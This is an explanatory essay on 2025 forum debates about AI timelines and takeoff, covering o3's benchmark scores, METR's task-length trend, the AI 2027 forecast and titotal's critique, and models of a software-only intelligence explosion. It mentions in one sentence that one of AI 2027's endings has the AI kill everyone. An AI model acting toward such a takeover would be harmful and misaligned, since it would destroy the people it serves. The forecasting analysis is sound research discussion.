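# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum argued about AI timelines and takeoff in 2025

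## The evidence from o3 and METR's task-length trend

LessWrong is a public discussion forum that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and much of the discussion there is about the future of AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. People who work at AI companies argue on both sites with forecasters, academics and hobbyists, often in long comment threads.

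In 2025 much of that argument was about timelines and takeoff. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities by year. The level is often AGI (artificial general intelligence), loosely an AI that can do almost any cognitive task. Takeoff refers to how AI capability grows once AI can do most AI research itself, including how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

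A forecaster can summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or by its mode, the single most likely year. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so the probabilities tend to have a long tail on the late side, and the mode comes out earlier than the median. For example, someone can think 2028 is the most likely year and still have a median of 2033.

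Two pieces of evidence shaped the year's debate: OpenAI's o3 model, announced just before Christmas 2024, and a graph published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### OpenAI's o3 and training on checkable problems

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first "reasoning" model, o1. Such models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Zach Stein-Perlman gathered the scores in a LessWrong post titled *o3*. On FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, o3 got 25%, where the previous best was 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, it scored 71.7%, up from 48.9%. On ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times the computing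 power, it reached 87.5%, at a cost of thousands of dollars a puzzle.

The FrontierMath score was less startling than it first looked. A quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate work or school olympiads, and only another quarter resembled early research. OpenAI's chart also had a lower bar at about 7%, which Stein-Perlman took to be the score with one attempt per problem.

Forum readers cared at least as much about how OpenAI had achieved o3's results. Its researchers attributed o3 to more of the reinforcement learning that had produced o1. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions. This works best where checking is easy and certain, as with a numerical answer, a formal proof or code that can be tested. OpenAI had gone from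 a preview of o1 to o3 in a little over three months. If the gains continued, a company could keep improving its models by running more of the same training.

So some readers expected larger training runs of this kind to bring very fast progress in 2025. One commenter thought that another upgrade or two would produce a "narrow AGI", an AI at human level in coding and mathematics but well below it elsewhere. These gaps would hardly matter, in the commenter's view, because such a system could speed up AI research and acquire the missing abilities later. Others thought it would be easy to add what o3 lacked, chiefly lasting memory and the ability to manage its own work.

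The most developed doubt in the comments on *o3* was that brute force might explain the gains. The biggest jump was on FrontierMath, a test well suited to generating thousands of candidate solutions and keeping one that checks out. ARC-AGI had already been partly solved by crude enumeration of small programs. The high computing cost also suggested brute force. A later comment passed on a rumour that o3 generated a thousand separate chains of thought and gave the most common answer. If so, any single attempt was probably wrong on the puzzles that o3 solved with 1,024 attempts but missed with six.

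A commenter in the same thread described two ways the gains might spread to work that no program can check. A model could act as its own judge by writing a hundred business plans, picking the one it rates highest, and training on that choice. Or practice on mathematics and code might give it a general sense of which lines of thought are promising. Both routes depend on how well the model can distinguish good ideas from slightly better ones. If it rates each idea at its true quality plus some error, then with an error of 0.05 it can reliably pick an idea worth 99.6 over one worth 99.4. With an error of 0.5 its choice is more or less random, and extra attempts help very little. The commenter guessed that the errors grow as tasks move further from what a machine can verify, and had some evidence for this: o1 was far ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics but not much better at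 other things.

Other sceptics emphasised reliability, arguing that an agent that cannot notice and repair its own mistakes fails in most jobs, however clever it is at its best. One of them made an important exception for AI research. Narrow gains would shorten timelines, even without carrying over to other work, where the research consists of making code run faster or reducing a measured error, because a program can check the result. They would do much less where it consists of deciding which experiment is worth running.

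METR eventually tested both kinds of work. Newsroom America relayed the results in November 2026 in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. Models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap almost two years after o3, but they don't show how fast models had been improving at work that calls for judgment.

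### How METR measured task length

Scores like o3's are hard to turn into a forecast because models soon max out each test, and scores on different tests aren't comparable. METR instead measured every task by how long it takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Sixty-six were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven ran from a minute to about 30 hours, including writing a script to convert data from one format to another, which took people 56 minutes. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

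The team timed more than 800 human attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly by professionals with about five years' experience. A task's length was the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. They then ran 13 leading models released since 2019 on the tasks, about eight times per task, and marked each run a success or a failure against a human-level threshold.

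Next, for each model, they fitted a curve of success against task length:

*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives *h* and β. When a task's length equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

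Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This four-to-one ratio implies a β of about 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are about *h* to *t*. For an eight-hour task, the odds are 59 to 480, or a chance of about 11%.

Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, horizons grow roughly 3.3 times a year. The 80% horizons doubled at practically the same rate. A fit to 2024's models alone gave a doubling time of three to four months.

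The failed runs give some indication of what had changed. A 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

Kwa and colleagues then extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from o1's 39 minutes takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release at the past rate. Their 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031. On the faster recent trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. The interval accounts for measurement noise but not for any change in the trend or any failure of the tasks to represent real work, which they considered the larger part of the uncertainty.

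METR measured o3 in April 2025, when OpenAI released it, and the result strengthened the case for the faster trend. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, which is above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, guessed on the forum that horizons would now double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, the kind that companies can use for reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. The earlier dispute over o3 was also about the difference between these two kinds of task.

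The faster pace might not last. The original paper acknowledged that training models to act as agents could have given a one-time boost, though its authors thought such training was more likely to speed the trend up. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of the computing budget and companies could no longer scale it so cheaply.

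### Objections to the measurement

The graph quickly became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI would soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. A long critique on LessWrong in spring 2025 objected to that reading, arguing that people had mistaken a result about tidy software tasks for a forecast of AGI within five years. It had little criticism of METR, whose own paper gives most of the caveats.

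One caveat is that the people METR timed were skilled but had never seen the code before. METR gave five issues from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of work by a person who knows the project. The critique adjusted for this by a factor of ten, and for requiring 80% success instead of 50% by a factor of five. The combined factor of 50 equals 5.6 doublings, which delays every milestone by 40 months.

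A commenter replied that the factor of ten would not hold for long tasks, because it reflects months of accumulated familiarity applied to a job of ten minutes or an hour. On a month-long job, a newcomer can learn the code along the way and might need two months in all. That seems right for forecasts of month-long work, and the critique's author partly agreed. But the 2025 horizons are still a poor description of what those models could do for an experienced programmer. METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer.

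METR also had a more general answer to objections of this sort. Under exponential growth, an error in the measured horizons has little effect on the forecast unless it changes the growth rate. If every horizon is really half as long as measured, AI reaches a one-month horizon about seven months later than forecast, compared with 4.8 years later if the doubling time is really twice as long.

The slope of the trend could depend on how tidy the tasks are. A program scores all of them, none involves working with other people, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to what a task's length would predict. The trend still held on tasks under an hour, where success rose by about 40 points from early 2023 to 2025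 on both the messier and the cleaner half. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR therefore showed that mild messiness does not slow the trend, but had no data on severe messiness. In follow-up work, it found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

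The data were also thin, with the fast trend in the original paper resting on six models. Horizons for individual models had wide error bars too, but Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single point because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises all the models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports that judgment. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

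METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), enlarged the set to 228 tasks, lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and by May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurement that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the new figures as a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about 8 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months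 about 37 hours. Although the task sets differ, the four-month rate was clearly closer to the new figure.

The remaining objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for dependable work. Kwa and colleagues estimate that 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) projects that models will take 14 months to go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time. Many jobs need far higher reliability than 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted curve would give a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. That figure is unreliable, since METR does not report 99% horizons because it lacks enough short, cleanly timed tasks, but it shows how sharply a demand for reliability reduces the range of tasks a model can be used for.

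How useful a model is when it fails half the tasks of a given length also depends on whether it fails the same ones each time. If it did, an employer could learn which tasks to hand over, but if every task were a toss-up, someone would have to check all the output. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the others.

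LessWrong users disagreed about how much METR's trend should change anyone's timelines. The LessWrong critic had planned to conclude that the trend was strong evidence against AGI, strongly defined, arriving within five years, because it predicted only a 50% success rate on tidy month-long software tasks by then. METR's result for o3 forced a change to that conclusion. Commenters also objected to the claim that the study said little about AGI. One pointed out that anyone who would have moved to later dates if the trend had reached month-long tasks in twenty years should be willing to move to earlier dates when it reached them in five, or in two and a half at the recent pace. Readers who already expected AGI by 2027 had reason to push their dates back a little, while those who had thought that nearly impossible had reason to bring theirs forward. All of these readings assumed that the trend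 was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but some forecasters on the forum expected it to bend upward, with each doubling quicker than the last.

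## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

The best-known forecast built on an upward-bending trend was *AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and the researchers Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It tells a month-by-month story in which the leading AI company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The company uses it to speed up research and soon has superintelligence. The story has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

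The year in AI 2027's title was closer to the authors' mode, though many readers took it for a median forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they set the story's dates, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was later still. AI 2027 mentions the difference in a footnote. The authors considered moving the story back a year, but decided this would take a lot of work and change none of its implications.

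### Two routes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) argued for the date in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*. Under their definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. They used two methods to estimate when this would happen.

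The simpler method was to extend METR's time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends this as a starting point, but not as a complete forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024. They then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised this to 10 years on METR's tidier tasks, partly because METR had not timed top experts. He was very unsure of the figure, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

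They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released. They also shortened the timeline to account for how much AI would help AI research along the way.

Lifland preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". The forecasters first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR, and then how long it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder, one obstacle at a time. At 2024's rate of progress, Lifland's central estimates were 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 to handle large codebases, 6 to work without automatic feedback, 3 to handle several projects and a company's specialised work, and 7 to become fast and cheap enough. He added 5.5 months for anything he had missed.

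The trend extension method gave Lifland and Jurkovic the same median, 2027. With the benchmarks and gaps method, Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027, while three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032. When the forecasters also allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, their medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

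### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasts made by extending a trend depend heavily on its assumed shape. Lifland gave 45% probability to steady exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, and Jurkovic's numbers were similar. These shapes exclude any help from AI. The model adds that separately, so even the "exponential" case accelerates.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take *T*₀ · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α. Solving for *n* gives the horizon at time *t*:

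*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows to infinity as the bracket shrinks to zero. This happens at *t* = *T*₀/α = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, or around the end of 2028. The starting horizon *H*₀ only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect that date.

The table shows how long each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to the two forecasters' thresholds. It leaves out AI speed-ups and counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

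| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The difference delays the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve but by about eight months on the superexponential one. Someone who accepts the superexponential curve can therefore be very unsure what a superhuman coder requires and still expect one before 2029.

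### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who posts as titotal worked through the model's code and published a long critique, arguing that the model's structure had little support from either theory or data. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors, and he and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. The AI 2027 team published a much longer reply in December.

One of titotal's examples came from a Reddit user who had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. This is largely because of the superexponential curve, on which starting 36 doublings further back delays Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months. The forecasters answered that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They argued that the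 difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a 15-nanosecond AI should have a much longer doubling time. By the model's own rule, it would be about 16 years. This is a good answer to the experiment, but the forecast still depends on *T*₀ and α.

Lifland and Jurkovic had good evidence for *T*₀ and almost none for α. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if α were 5% and after 30 months if it were 15%, yet the original model fixed α at exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland had already begun to vary α in a May update, which moved his medians by only a month. That small change offers limited reassurance, because spreading guesses around the same central value mostly widens a forecast without shifting its middle.

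titotal also ran the model backwards. Lifland had estimated that AI tools made software research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, with exponential growth in between. Continued into the past, this growth gave a figure of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had then been slowing researchers down. The authors traced this to a bug. They had meant to apply the growth only to the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been going 1.87 times as fast, where the code had 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

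A more embarrassing problem was a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed METR's data running into a steep upward curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of it, noting that OpenAI's new models landed on the curve. But Lifland had drawn the curve separately from the timelines model, as a rough picture of the story. He made each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%, and a coding error distorted the curve further. One commenter called the graph's inclusion deceptive. The *AI 2027* team apologised, and added that a typical run of the real model reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027 had shorter horizons in 2025 than the graph showed. OpenAI's new models would have beaten that run, so the wrong graph had made the evidence for short timelines look weaker. That seems right, but beating that run shows only that horizons were growing quickly, not that the growth was superexponential.

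In the second method, the write-up also differed from the code. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of this fit. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. They had also guessed the curve's upper limit. When titotal let the data determine it, the curve levelled off close to the existing scores and AI never matched the best humans. Lifland and Jurkovic reasonably rejected that version, since known solutions to the problems already scored about twice as high. They defended adjusting the fit by judgment, but agreed that they had explained it badly and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. They later dropped the step.

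titotal's most general objection was that METR's 11 data points could not distinguish between very different futures. To show this, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. One was the model's superexponential curve, with α at about 8%, and the other was a gentler curve whose growth rate rises steadily. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first had reached infinity and the second was at a few months. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. Lifland simply found the gentler curve less plausible. The choice between the curves, then, comes down to arguments about how AI abilities develop.

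The authors paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, whose suggestions had led to the May update. That update had moved Lifland's trend-extension median 18 months later, mostly because it modeled diminishing returns to research better. Together with the bug fix, which added nine months, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model that December and put full automation of coding three to five years later.

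### Whether the trend should bend upward

The original write-up gave thin reasons for the superexponential curve. One was the faster doubling since 2024, which the authors later agreed was weak evidence. Another was that companies were releasing their models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument. Even so, by December they thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, because they had come to trust two conceptual arguments more.

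Kokotajlo had made early versions of both arguments in March 2025, in the comments on METR's announcement of its results. He asked readers to imagine an AI that could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years. On an exponential trend, the AI would need four more doublings to manage 160-year tasks, but he found it hard to see what it could still be missing. He also argued that humans have only a limited number of skills that AIs lack. Many of these skills matter in hour-long tasks, but very few matter in ten-day tasks without also mattering in one-day tasks. If AIs pick up skills at a constant rate, later doublings should come faster.

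Some commenters doubted that what AI lacks is a set of separate skills. They suggested the limit might be something like working memory, which can keep improving gradually without ever being complete. Another commenter questioned what a very long horizon means. METR takes its human times only from successful attempts, so proving Fermat's Last Theorem would count as a task of about seven years, the time Andrew Wiles took, even though generations of mathematicians had failed at it. An AI that completed half of all such tasks would arguably be better than any human, yet its measured horizon would be finite. The commenter also pointed out that requiring an infinite horizon for AGI is no reason to expect it sooner. The requirement adds a milestone, so someone who had expected AGI at a one-year horizon should, if anything, expect it later. Kokotajlo came away less confident in the argument from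 definition and more interested in the argument about skills.

The December reply tried to repair the first argument by defining success relative to people. Under this definition, an AI passes a task if it finishes as quickly as the company's own staff would, using a fair share of the computing power. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would then have no limit on its horizon, and if a finite amount of progress is enough to build one, the trend must eventually exceed any exponential. To show that this need not require perfect reliability, Lifland imagined human coders running 100 times faster, who could try a task 100 times while an ordinary coder tried once. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time.

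That only helps if the coders can tell which attempt succeeded, and this is hardest in work that no program can check. The argument also may not fit the data the model uses. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that horizons measured against human performance are probably heading for infinity at a finite date, while METR's horizons, which require the same success rate at every length, are probably growing exponentially. If so, the argument holds for horizons measured against human performance, but the model extrapolates METR's.

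The second argument is that getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire field by field, while getting from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on general skills. These include planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes, and they carry over from one long project to another. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because the world has far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. titotal also asked what would cause the growth at the top of the curve, where the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. AI help with research cannot be the cause, because the model counts it separately, and five weeks is too short for much new data or hardware.

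Both arguments are stronger evidence that growth will eventually become faster than exponential than that it already was at a 15-minute horizon. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of each doubling separately, he found the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it because he had no better curve that was as simple. The horizon at which the effect starts makes a large difference. If growth stays exponential up to a one-month horizon and the 10% rule applies only after that, reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold takes about 65 months, compared with 73 under purely exponential growth and 37 under the original curve.

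In 2025 METR left superexponential growth out of its own forecast because, as Thomas Kwa explained on the forum, the data couldn't show whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster than the last. METR (2026) still thinks there is a good case for eventual superexponential growth, but warns that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to the exact form it takes. A LessWrong user tested this on the replacement model by removing superexponential growth, which moved the date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

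Later measurements haven't settled whether time horizons are growing exponentially or superexponentially. By November 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have given a 50% horizon of about 25 hours, and the superexponential curve would have given about 60. METR's figure of about a working week falls between them, and steady doubling about every four months would explain it as well as superexponential growth would.

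### Acting on a flawed model

titotal's strongest words were for people who had made life decisions on the basis of *AI 2027*. In physics, a model earns that kind of trust through solid theory or success against data, and this one had neither. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The AI 2027 forecasters replied that people can't avoid acting on some view of when AGI will arrive. Law school costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career, so a student who enrolls without considering AGI is in effect betting that it is far away. They thought that a rough model combined with judgment was better than judgment alone, and that their model was still among the best available. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

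One commenter was dissatisfied with this defence, arguing that if the authors chose the curve and then chose sensitive parameters because they felt right, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. The commenter still gave weight to the authors' intuitions because of their record on AI forecasts, but objected to presenting those intuitions as an extrapolation. The project's history supports this objection. Kokotajlo said that the group had mostly finished *AI 2027* before METR published its graph, and that they had worked on the story and its supplements at the same time, using the timelines model largely as a check. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5% of the effort that went into the story. Such a check could have exposed a contradiction in the authors' views, but could not provide much independent support for them.

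Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sided mostly with AI 2027. He called the substance of the critique excellent and agreed that the model needed more uncertainty almost everywhere. He would have kept something like the simpler method and used the list of gaps only to inform his judgment. The thresholds troubled him more than they did titotal, since Lifland and Jurkovic differed widely in the first method and agreed exactly in the second. But he thought titotal wanted more precision than any forecast of human affairs could offer. In his view the criticisms changed the dates but not the underlying story, in which AI speeds up AI research by doing more and more of it. He found 2027 plausible, although his own median was substantially later.

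Mowshowitz seems right for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, since a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 warrants much the same precautions as a 55% chance. But other decisions depend on the year. For a student starting a three-year law degree in autumn 2025, the original median fell before graduation and the corrected one more than a year after it.

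## Whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips

*AI 2027* forecast superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder. A year is too short to design better chips and manufacture them in quantity, so nearly all of that progress would have to come from software, meaning algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Forum writers call this a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, with no additional chips.

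### The feedback loop

Once AI can do all of AI research, better software leads to more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or smarter ones. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the one before, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and keep getting shorter so quickly that, in this example, progress becomes infinite after eight months.

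The general version is a standard growth model from economics. If *A* is the level of software and *L* the amount of research labour, software grows at the proportional rate

*g* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When AI does the research, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, so *g* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last.

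The table shows this for λ = 0.6, assuming that the first doubling takes one month. Eth and Davidson estimated that a doubling took about six months in early 2025.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in the first year | Software gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 23.5 | 12 million-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 4,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 8.1 | 270-fold |

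The top and bottom rows differ enormously, but even in the bottom row, four years' worth of software progress happens in one year. An *r* below 1 means that progress slows from its initial pace, which might be very fast.

### Estimating r

*r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. That makes it possible to estimate *r* while humans still do the research, roughly by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

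The research group Epoch estimated an *r* of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers to measure effort. Its central estimates in other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general, which improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, giving an *r* of 4. Since none of these estimates include gains from fine-tuning or from entirely new abilities, they settled on a range of 1 to 4.

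But computing power grew quickly during the period these figures cover. More chips allow more and larger experiments, so the calculation overstates how much of the progress came from researchers' work. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for this, which leaves it unclear whether progress would accelerate.

How far to lower *r* depends on how much of the progress in algorithms came from having more chips. One LessWrong user, who thought a software-only explosion was about 50% likely to be feasible, estimated that algorithms were getting three to four times better each year, with 1.6 times as much labour and four times as much hardware. If the hardware produced nearly all of that improvement, the returns to labour are weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute a weight of about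 two-thirds. Holding compute fixed then cuts the effective *r* to about a third of its value, which puts it below 1. The post proposes measuring the effect directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

Eth and Davidson thought AI researchers could get around much of the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And with almost unlimited labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

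Training time could also limit how fast AI speeds up its own development, because a leading model takes months to train and each generation may have to finish training before it can design the next. Eth and Davidson suggested using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model larger. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

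### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a forecast. They imagined an AI company replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and held its chips fixed from then on. Their model has three inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
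- **Returns to software research.** *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This allows for compute bottlenecks and for AIs getting smarter as well as more numerous.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. *r* falls as software approaches the limit, and reaches zero there.

They put a 60% chance on AI making at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and a 40% chance on it doing so within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances were 20% and 10%. They attributed half of recent progress to software and half to added compute, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of software progress alone.

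The 60% figure depends heavily on the first input, which came mostly from surveys of AI researchers and guesses about what abundant AI labour could do. A sixfold speed-up that held steady for a year would be enough, and the distribution for this input (spread evenly on a logarithmic scale) gives a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. Fitting ten years of progress into one, by contrast, generally requires *r* to stay high while software improves by many orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden called the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

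### Whether experiments would hold AI back

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, made a simpler objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If waiting on experiments takes a third of research time, for example, unlimited coding speed makes research at most three times as fast.

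*AI 2027* assumed much larger gains. In its takeoff model, a superhuman coder makes research 5 times as fast. The multiplier rises to 25 for an AI that can do the best human researcher's job, 250 for a vastly better AI researcher, and 2,000 for full superintelligence. The forecast depended on these multipliers. The forecasters guessed that humans with no extra chips would need 19 years to get from the AI that matches the best human researcher to the vastly better one. That work would take nine months at 25 times the speed and less than a month at 250 times.

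*AI 2027*'s supplement had anticipated the objection. It argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Newman answered that research also involves many other tasks, such as collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that being excellent at one task can't always make up for being slow at another.

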